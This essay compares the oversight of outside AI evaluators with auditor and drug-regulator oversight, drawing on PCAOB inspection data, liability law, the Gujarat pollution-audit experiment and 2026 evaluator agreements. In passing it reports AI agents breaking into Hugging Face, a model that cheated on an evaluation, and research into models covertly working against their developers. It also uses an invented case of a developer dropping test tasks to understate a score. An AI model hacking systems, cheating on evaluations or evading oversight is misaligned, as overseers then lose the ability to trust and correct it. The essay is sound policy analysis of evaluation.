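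The defence failed in a 1968 case about BarChris, a company that built bowling alleys. Its auditor, Peat Marwick, had sent an accountant to check whether anything important had changed since the last accounts. He spent about 20 hours on the review, questioned the managers and accepted their answers without verifying them. An AI evaluator that interviews a developer's staff but never opens the logs would be doing much the same.

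Rule 10b-5 covers false statements to anyone who buys or sells shares, including statements in ordinary annual accounts. Under this rule, the investor must prove that the auditor acted knowingly or, according to lower courts, recklessly. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the president of a small brokerage had run a fake investment scheme for years and forbidden anyone else to open his mail. The investors argued that a competent auditor would have noticed the mail rule and asked about it. The Supreme Court ruled that negligence was not enough to make the auditor liable under Rule 10b-5.

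A 1995 law made these suits harder to win. Investors must now set out specific facts that strongly suggest the auditor knew or was reckless, and they usually can't demand its documents until a judge has accepted those facts as sufficient. So they usually must do this without seeing the auditor's working papers, which contain the best evidence of recklessness.

The same law introduced *proportionate liability*. Suppose investors lose $100 million, the company is bankrupt, and a jury holds the auditor 10% responsible. Under the old rule, the auditor could have owed the whole $100 million. It now owes $10 million, or at most $15 million when others can't pay their shares, with an exception for small investors who have lost a large part of their savings. An auditor is still liable for the full loss if it knowingly took part in the fraud or loses a Section 11 case.

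Proportionate liability is fairer to a firm that made a modest mistake. It also protects the market, since four firms audit most large companies and one ruinous verdict could reduce them to three. But it weakens deterrence most when the client goes bankrupt, which is when investors lose the most.

German law left EY even less exposed over Wirecard, the payments company whose €1.9 billion turned out not to exist. It capped an auditor's liability for negligence at €4 million per audit of a listed company, and Germany raised the cap only after the scandal. In 2023 the country's audit regulator fined EY €500,000, fined five of its auditors up to €300,000 each, and barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients. The ban was surely a heavier punishment than the firm's fine, which was less than 0.03% of the missing money.

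### What the inspectors look for

Lawsuits begin after a disaster, but PCAOB inspectors can find a bad audit earlier. The board inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year, and firms with fewer at least every three years.

Inspectors chose 64 of Deloitte's audits in 2025: 48 because they looked risky, 12 at random and four for a team that studies emerging problems. They read only part of each audit, usually the difficult areas, such as revenue. A *Part I.A deficiency* means that, in the inspectors' view, the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it signed. At one consumer goods company, for example, Deloitte tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record some of the company's revenue, and used too small a sample to test the revenue itself.

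Deloitte had such deficiencies in three of the 64 audits inspected. If all 64 had been picked at random, three failures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. But the sample leans towards risky audits, and the PCAOB says it does not represent the firm's work as a whole. Inspectors had chosen all three of the failed audits for risk.

The inspectors also record criticisms of a firm's quality controls. By law, the PCAOB publishes these only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to cooperate, but its clients may not know about the problems during that year.

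### The sudden improvement of 2025

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at each of the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
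| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate was also 26% in 2022. In 2025, 20 of 256 audits were deficient, down from 50 of 255 the year before.

In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, finds the drop hard to believe. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% for 2025. He puts the chance that luck explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000, and the chance for EY alone at 1 in 6,000. An AI model did the calculations and he checked them. They make luck an unlikely explanation but don't show whether audits got better or inspectors became more lenient.

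Kramer suspects that inspectors have become more lenient. Since President Trump returned to office, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce staff. Audit firms can ask the board to change a draft report, and after the board approves it they can ask the SEC to review the findings. The previous year, the board dated all the Big Four reports the same day, but this time it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Kramer thinks some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings that the staff had proposed. The board's chair and his chief of staff both used to work at EY, whose rate fell furthest among the Big Four. Neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said whether former EY staff stood aside.

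Kramer admits that the evidence for this is circumstantial and that an explanation based on interference piles one speculation on another. But he thinks it is even more speculative to suppose that four firms transformed their work in a single year.

The firms also have a reasonable case that their audits improved. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Rates were already falling before the new board arrived, and in March 2025 the PCAOB, under its previous leadership, credited the 2024 improvement to its own pressure on firms. According to Ho and Flook, preliminary findings in 2025 already pointed to further progress. BDO and Grant Thornton improved as well, though a lenient inspector could also have caused that.

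A change in which audits the inspectors picked could also have lowered the rate. Deloitte's report allows a partial check. In both years, the inspectors chose 48 of its audits for risk and 12 at random, and they looked at revenue in 51 audits in 2025, up from 43. These counts give no sign that the inspectors looked less, but they don't show whether the inspectors judged what they found by the same standard.

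Comparing the staff's draft findings with the published reports could settle the dispute, but federal law keeps the drafts, the firms' objections and any SEC review secret. Firms may show this material to their clients' audit committees, and Kramer suggests that the committees ask for it and that Congress investigate. For now, both accounts fit the public evidence. Better audits probably explain part of the fall, since it began earlier and reached all six firms, but the 8% figure deserves less trust than the earlier ones. An inspector of AI evaluators would face the same suspicion if it worked in secret and its leaders came from the firms it inspected.

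### Do deficient audits matter?

The accounting profession says the public reads too much into deficiency rates, high or low. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a statement from the profession's trade group, the Center for Audit Quality, points out that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed at the six firms in 2025 led the client to restate its accounts. By the firms' figures, 39 of the 312 had a Part I.A deficiency, so 38 of those 39 clients may have had sound accounts.

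This is a fair warning that an audit deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts are false. But restatement counts are also a poor measure of what the inspectors missed. The PCAOB says it often can't tell whether a client's accounts were wrong, because it sees the auditor's papers and the company's public filings but has no direct access to the company's books or managers.

The restatement rate also understates how much deficiencies matter, because the accounts are usually correct even when an auditor skips a test. Most companies have the cash they claim to have, so an auditor who never asks the bank will rarely approve a false balance. EY's reliance on screenshots at Wirecard would have been harmless at nearly any other client.

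The narrow scope of these inspections would suit AI evaluations. An inspector could check whether an evaluator had read the 92 sampled transcripts, kept notes on each and followed up on the mistakes, without access to the developer's systems. The evaluator would need to keep its working papers, as US auditors must for seven years, and it and the inspector would have to protect any secrets in them.

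### Do inspections and lawsuits improve audits?

Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, which made it possible to compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies by whether the board could inspect them. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the PCAOB began inspecting their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

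When a company goes public, its auditor faces stricter liability for the accounts in the registration statement, which fall under Section 11, than for later annual accounts, which mostly fall under Rule 10b-5. *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg, 2008) found that auditors charged more under Section 11 and that the accounts they approved were more cautious. Companies change in many other ways when they go public, so liability may not fully explain these differences.

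These studies all point the same way, but none of them assigned auditors to different rules at random. Researchers in India did.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested in a two-year experiment with 473 factories whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

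The researchers left about half of the factories under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid a fixed fee, so the factory had no control over the money.
- Another team went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

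Under the old system, auditors placed many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement cannot be explained only by honest firms replacing dishonest ones. The factories with reformed audits then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

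This experiment is the strongest evidence that how a checker is hired and paid changes what it reports. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because most of them were introduced together. The regulator could also fine a factory or shut it down, so its owners had reason to fear an honest report. Pollution is easier to recheck than many judgements about AI, because anyone with the right equipment can return and measure the same chimney.

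Transcripts do allow a version of the repeat visit, in which a second reader rereads a random sample of the 92 transcripts that the first checker read. Suppose the first checker had overlooked three wrong marks, enough to suggest that the true score was at the threshold. Rereading 10 transcripts would catch at least one of the three errors about 30% of the time, and rereading 30 would do so about 70% of the time. Even the smaller sample would make carelessness risky for a checker who expected to do many such checks.

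### Who pays AI evaluators

In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI evaluation to the bond-rating business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, so they could effectively shop around for the rating they wanted. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

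AI evaluators depend on developers for access and tools as well as money. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told the same outlet that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR testified about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model that METR ran with those credits came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

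Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The PCAOB already gets most of its money in a similar way, through a fee on listed companies. With a pool, a developer could no longer threaten to withhold payment, but it could still threaten to refuse access, so it would also have to give up its choice of evaluator. In Gujarat, the factories lost control of both payment and the choice of auditor.

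If developers paid into the pool for each evaluation, they would have a reason to want fewer and shorter ones. A levy based on a company's revenue or computing power would cost the same however closely the evaluators looked.

In 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would choose which credit rating agency rated each new mortgage-type bond. The final law only asked the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Bond sellers and the large agencies preferred the existing system. The leading AI companies may be easier to persuade, because at least one supports pooled payment, but they haven't yet had to accept an evaluator they didn't choose.

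Random assignment would also be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where many firms could take the same readings. Few groups can judge whether a model has fixed a bug in a large training run. If only three evaluators can do the work, choosing among them at random changes less, and each will still worry about its reputation with the companies. A developer might also object that one of the three could employ a rival's former staff. A rule that let the developer reject one evaluator, with a published reason, would address this objection without letting it choose its own evaluator.

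### California, Illinois and the White House

California has begun to regulate AI evaluators before requiring anyone to use them. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for outside assessors and a registry of auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 requires a state agency to choose and oversee *independent verification organisations*, bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, by 1 January 2028. Each must report annually to the agency and the legislature, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates the registry and sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity.

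Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028 of whether developers have met their legal duties, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. These audits might or might not include recounting a sealed suite, depending on how auditors read the law. Several bills in Congress would also require independent audits, but none has become law.

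On 18 November 2026, Newsom published a report by four experts he had asked to recommend further steps. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that companies should have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, against standards set by the state. According to CalMatters, the report also recommends that the state license evaluators, withdraw the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning evaluators itself. These proposals are close to the Gujarat system, with the PCAOB's power over auditors added. They have no legal force until the legislature acts, and it doesn't return until 7 December.

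The report suggests funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This seems likely to work against the other proposals, because a percentage surcharge would be larger for a thorough evaluation than for a superficial one.

People who want outside checks also disagree about whether the law should require them. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal duties prevent companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then struggle to get deeper changes. The PCAOB's experience suggests both are partly right. Listed companies can't skip their audit, but in 2023 more than a quarter of the Big Four audits that inspectors examined lacked sufficient evidence for the auditor's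 opinion.

The federal approach, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised that each company would monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

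The board committee resembles the audit committee of Sarbanes-Oxley, but the accord requires it only to oversee the evaluators and receive their reports, not to hire them or set their pay. The accord names no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and it leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves. Desai adds that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different evaluations. An independent committee could still adopt the missing rules now, since the accord doesn't prevent it from choosing the evaluator and paying from its own budget.

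### Who could sue over a false evaluation

Suppose the developer in the invented example reported a score of 38% when the true score, including the dropped tasks, was 44%. An outside evaluator approved the 38% without looking at the logs. The developer released the model without extra safeguards, and criminals used it to steal $200 million from a bank. Several people might want to sue the evaluator, but each would struggle to succeed.

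Investors in the developer could try suing under Rule 10b-5, but they would need to show that the evaluator was at least reckless and that the false report cost them money. False accounts usually make a company look richer than it is, so its share price falls when the truth comes out. Because a false capability score makes the model look weaker than it is, the correction might lead to a costly recall, or it might persuade investors that the developer's technology was better than they had thought. Section 11 wouldn't help unless the developer had put the report in a registration statement and the evaluator had agreed to be named there as an expert.

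A customer who bought the model because of the report would face an older obstacle to suing the evaluator. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on an audited balance sheet that turned out to be false. New York's highest court refused to let it sue the auditor for negligence, fearing that accountants would owe unlimited sums to anyone who happened to read their work. Many states have since relaxed this rule for readers who the auditor knew would rely on its report, but the general public rarely qualifies. Only the client could always sue for negligence, and a client that wanted a low score has little reason to sue because the score was wrongly low.

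The bank has the clearest loss. It could sue the developer, as California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. To win against the evaluator, the bank would have to show that the evaluator owed it a duty of care and that the missing safeguards would have stopped the theft. American courts are generally reluctant to find such a duty for purely financial losses, but they might be more willing to find one for physical injuries. In France, women with breast implants made from industrial silicone sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified the manufacturer's quality controls. An appeal court confirmed in 2021 that the company had been negligent.

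Under an early draft of SB 813, if a model was certified when it caused injury or damage, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have given developers a reason to volunteer for checks, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The official summary of the final law does not include this presumption.

Making evaluators easier to sue could backfire. In 2010 Congress removed the exemption that had protected rating agencies from liability under Section 11. The agencies then refused to let bond sellers quote their ratings in registration statements. The rules required those ratings for many asset-backed bonds, so new sales stalled. Within days the SEC's staff said they would not enforce the requirement. AI evaluators could refuse just as easily, and a nonprofit with modest funds couldn't pay a $200 million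 judgment. Liability would make more sense for them with a cap, compulsory insurance and a clear standard for a competent evaluation. An evaluator who had read the sample and matched the logs could then rely on something like the due diligence defence.

A state can act without proving that anyone lost money. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a leading AI company. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it could cover a doctored results file that a developer gave to an evaluator, if a court accepted that a table of test results is a statement about catastrophic risk. A rule forbidding developers to mislead evaluators, modeled on the one that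 protects company auditors, would remove that doubt.

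## Deciding what becomes public

A checker that has recounted a sealed suite, read the transcripts and matched the logs still has to tell the public what it found without revealing the tasks. Drug regulators and auditors face a similar problem, and they release very different amounts of information. The FDA may publish hundreds of pages of argument about a single drug, while an auditor signs a few pages about a company with millions of transactions. In both cases the checker writes the conclusion, and the company can keep particular facts confidential but can't change that conclusion. In autumn 2026, AI companies and their evaluators were negotiating over whether to adopt the same arrangement.

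### The FDA's reviews and rejection letters

A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish the *action package*, the documents its staff wrote while reviewing the application, within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The package includes the medical and statistical reviews, and a summary that must record disagreements with the company and among FDA staff. An official who rejects the reviewers' conclusions has to explain why. The law treats a scientific review as the reviewer's own work, and neither managers nor the reviewer may change it once it is final.

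FDA staff decide what to black out. They remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information, much of it about how the company makes the drug. If they plan to release something the company has marked as confidential, the company gets five working days to object and can go to court if the agency rejects the objection. Staff don't treat a failed trial of an approved drug as a trade secret, which is why Turner's group could count the negative antidepressant trials.

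The package gives less detail on *supportive trials*, the smaller or earlier studies that back up the one or two large trials the decision rests on. A supportive trial may get only a paragraph or a table row, without enough numbers for a reader to recalculate the effect. The FDA doesn't routinely publish the sponsor's study reports, which would supply the missing detail. In 2018 it began a pilot to publish them, but it released reports for only one drug and ended the pilot two years later. When the agency approves a new use for an old drug, it has to publish the package only after three people have asked for it.

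Until 2025, companies largely controlled the news of a rejection. The FDA explains its reasons in a *complete response letter*. It used to keep the letter confidential if the drug never reached the market, so the company could describe it as it liked or say nothing. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. For 11 letters the company issued no press release, and for another 13 the release mentioned none of the FDA's reasons. The letters contained 687 criticisms, of which the companies mentioned 93 (14%). Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one company mentioned this.

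This is good evidence for letting the checker write the conclusion, because the companies could mislead readers without lying, by leaving out the worst criticisms. In July 2025 the FDA changed its practice and published more than 200 past rejection letters, mostly about drugs it had since approved. In September it added 89 letters about applications that were still pending or had been withdrawn, and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. Readers can now see the FDA's reasons for a rejection, but still not the full reviews behind them.

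### Europe's clinical reports

The EMA publishes an assessment report on each drug it evaluates, including those it refuses. Since 2016 its policy has also been to publish the company's clinical reports, which include the full study reports but not patient-level data. EMA assessors mostly work from the same documents, so an outsider can read much of what the regulator read.

The company proposes redactions and has to justify each one, and the EMA decides. In the policy's first year, the agency published about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. Redactions for commercial reasons affected about 0.01% of the pages, or roughly 130. Removing details that could identify patients was a separate and much larger job. Few passages qualified for commercial redaction when companies had to defend each one, although companies had warned that publication would expose their secrets.

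The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in 2020, in a case about Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Its maker, PTC Therapeutics, had tried to stop the EMA from releasing a study report to someone who requested it. The court refused to presume that such reports are confidential as a whole, so a company has to show how disclosing particular passages would harm it.

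The policy has been less reliable than the law behind the FDA's reviews. The EMA suspended most publication at the end of 2018, while Brexit was forcing it to move from London to Amsterdam, and made an exception for Covid-19 medicines. Publication restarted in 2023, at first only for drugs with new active ingredients. An AI company's voluntary promise to publish evaluations could lapse even more easily, since the EMA had a separate legal duty to publish its assessments.

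### An auditor's standard opinion

The auditor of a US-listed company gives its verdict in a standard form, usually that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances. The PCAOB's rules fix most of the wording and provide three alternative verdicts, which would be easy to adapt to a sealed suite.

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | A version for the invented suite |
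|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair | The 38% score stands |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for one stated matter | The score stands, except that the checker could not examine one group of tasks |
| Adverse | The accounts are not fair | The true score is 44%, above the threshold |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks the evidence to give an opinion | The developer withheld its compute logs, so the checker cannot rule out missing runs |

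Findings reported in a fixed form are hard to soften. A company can argue over whether an evaluator should call a problem "serious" or "notable", but it can't negotiate milder wording for an auditor's adverse opinion.

The form also hides problems that were fixed before the auditor signed. The SEC generally won't accept accounts with an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, so a company usually corrects its figures first. Readers then see the same clean opinion whether the auditor found nothing or argued with the managers for months. To give readers more information, the PCAOB began requiring auditors to report *critical audit matters*, starting with large companies in 2019. These are issues that the auditor raised, or had to raise, with the audit committee, that relate to a material part of the accounts, and that required especially difficult judgement. The auditor explains why each issue was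 difficult and how the audit dealt with it.

Under the rules, an auditor isn't expected to reveal facts that the client hasn't published, unless those facts are needed to explain why a matter was difficult. The auditor decides when an explanation needs a confidential fact. The working papers stay confidential, and the PCAOB at first withholds its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls.

Disclosure rules make it harder for a company to get rid of its auditor quietly. A company that changes its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any serious disagreements from the previous two years. The departing firm then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account, and the company must file the letter publicly.

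### When a verdict contains a secret

These practices suggest a rule for sealed suites that a developer may ask the checker to remove facts but not verdicts. But a verdict can reveal a fact. Suppose the developer in the invented example objects to publishing the 44% score because rivals could learn from it how capable an unreleased model is. The checker could drop the figure and report only that the true score is above the threshold and that the checker disagrees with the developer's exclusion of 40 tasks. Rivals would learn less, and the public would still know that the developer should have added safeguards.

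The checker should also be free to publish how many transcripts it read, how many mistakes it found and what access the developer refused, since none of this reveals a task. Task descriptions, model outputs and staff names could stay secret.

A rule about redactions protects readers only if the checker writes its own report, because a developer can otherwise avoid the rule by leaving evidence out of the document that the checker reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered an Anthropic report that contained no redactions on which Anthropic had asked METR to comment. But the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

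### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring those embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

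Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

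The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who reveals a trade secret usually only breaks a contract, while an FDA reviewer who does so commits a crime. A similar legal duty for evaluators could protect the secrets without giving the company any control over what evaluators write. Such control is risky because, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can be the same information that evaluators need to explain a risk.

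Evaluators had already set out their own terms. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations called for five things:

- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control, and no payment should depend on what they find.
- Each company should embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
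- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, and to speak to the company's board without a filter.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that survives such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff.

The letter would allow only time-limited redactions, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The time limit is a good idea, since most secrets about a model lose their value within a year or two. But the signatories don't specify who settles a dispute over a redaction. "Intellectual property" could cover nearly everything in a sealed suite, and if the developer decides what counts, the list of permitted reasons doesn't restrain it much. Many signatories run evaluation groups and would gain from these terms, though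 others are academics with less at stake.

### The terms that evaluators got

The arrangements of 2026 differ most in who can stop a report and what the evaluator may tell readers about the cuts.

| Arrangement | Company's power over publication | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on several developers, spring | Could redact any non-public information about itself, or withdraw partway | METR noted a cut only if it thought the cut highly relevant to its conclusions |
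| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post | That OpenAI required approval |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, October | Must approve the report | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic with METR, October | No veto, but can require narrowly defined redactions | METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing its content |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research, November | Can request redactions, including of evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

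The spring terms in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) were better than they look in that METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a notice, not a request for approval. METR also admitted that some interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without any note to readers. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and still published the unflattering finding that the model had cheated. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI changed anything in the post.

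Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described the three-tier system for outside evaluators that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier, and Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after its current review. That gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic during the review. Anthropic could remove this conflict of interest by promoting evaluators on a fixed date, whatever they find.

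Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story. The comparison fits METR's access but not its publishing. Bank inspectors can order changes, and the law keeps their reports on individual banks secret. METR cannot order changes, so publication is nearly all the leverage it has.

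Redactions can remove important evidence from a report even when its verdict is published. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded in a November report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that the redacted material included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic describes this work as separate from that of its embedded evaluators, so the October terms may not have applied.

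Like readers of an audit opinion, the public received a conclusion and little of the evidence. But an auditor knows that a PCAOB inspector may read its working papers, and no comparable body reads METR's. A second evaluator could fill that role by reading the uncut report and stating whether the published version represents it fairly.

### Apollo's terms with OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research published the most detailed terms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers. Each report will give Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

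These terms come close to the rule that redaction covers facts but not verdicts. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. A company could get around this, because almost any unfavourable finding about an unreleased model also contains confidential information. Apollo's right to explain how a cut affects its conclusions is therefore the more valuable protection.

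A stricter rule covers conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish anything based on them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

There is a fair case for this, because employees misremember things and pass on rumours, and others can later hold the company to a formal attestation. An FDA inspector wouldn't accept a doctor's recollection without a record either. But the inspector can write down what someone said without the clinic's agreement. The clinic can reply to the findings, but its reply doesn't replace them.

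Suppose an engineer tells a checker that the invented suite once had 240 tasks. If the checker has access to the compute logs, it could find the missing runs and publish what it found. Otherwise, it would have to ask the company to confirm the engineer's story, which would reveal to the company that someone had talked. If the company refused, the checker could report the refusal, which would alert careful readers, but it could not report the 40 missing tasks.

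OpenAI might easily guess which employee gave Apollo a piece of information. It selects the employees Apollo may speak with, and Apollo has to route any follow-up on confidential information through the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation.

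Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The terms do include one feature that the Evaluator Forum wanted, which is that the safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board will receive the full reports and can talk to the assessors directly. This resembles an auditor's access to the audit committee, and it means that redactions can hide findings from people outside the company but not from the directors.

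### Three dismissals

How frankly staff speak to evaluators also depends on what they think will happen to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI told AFP that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*). The accusation included passing material to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which drew on the *Wall Street Journal*. The reports didn't identify the material or the organisation, and the *Wall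 Street Journal* didn't connect the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation.

The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter denying that they had mishandled information. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives their individual accounts. Korbak believed that OpenAI's policies and norms allowed his contacts with the evaluators, which he used to build trust during the investigation. Balesni said he had worked with outsiders on keeping models' reasoning readable, with the support of executives and board members, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's inbox. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting,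 that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she had reported opening a sensitive email by mistake.

The next day OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns. It said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but gave no details, citing the privacy of employment matters. Outsiders therefore can't judge the central claim. Both sides may be partly right. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its policies while the Hugging Face investigation was under way, so they could have broken a new rule by following earlier practice.

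Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that the researchers also feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon embedded evaluators. OpenAI instead signed its four agreements the following month, but Korbak argued that the agreements fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

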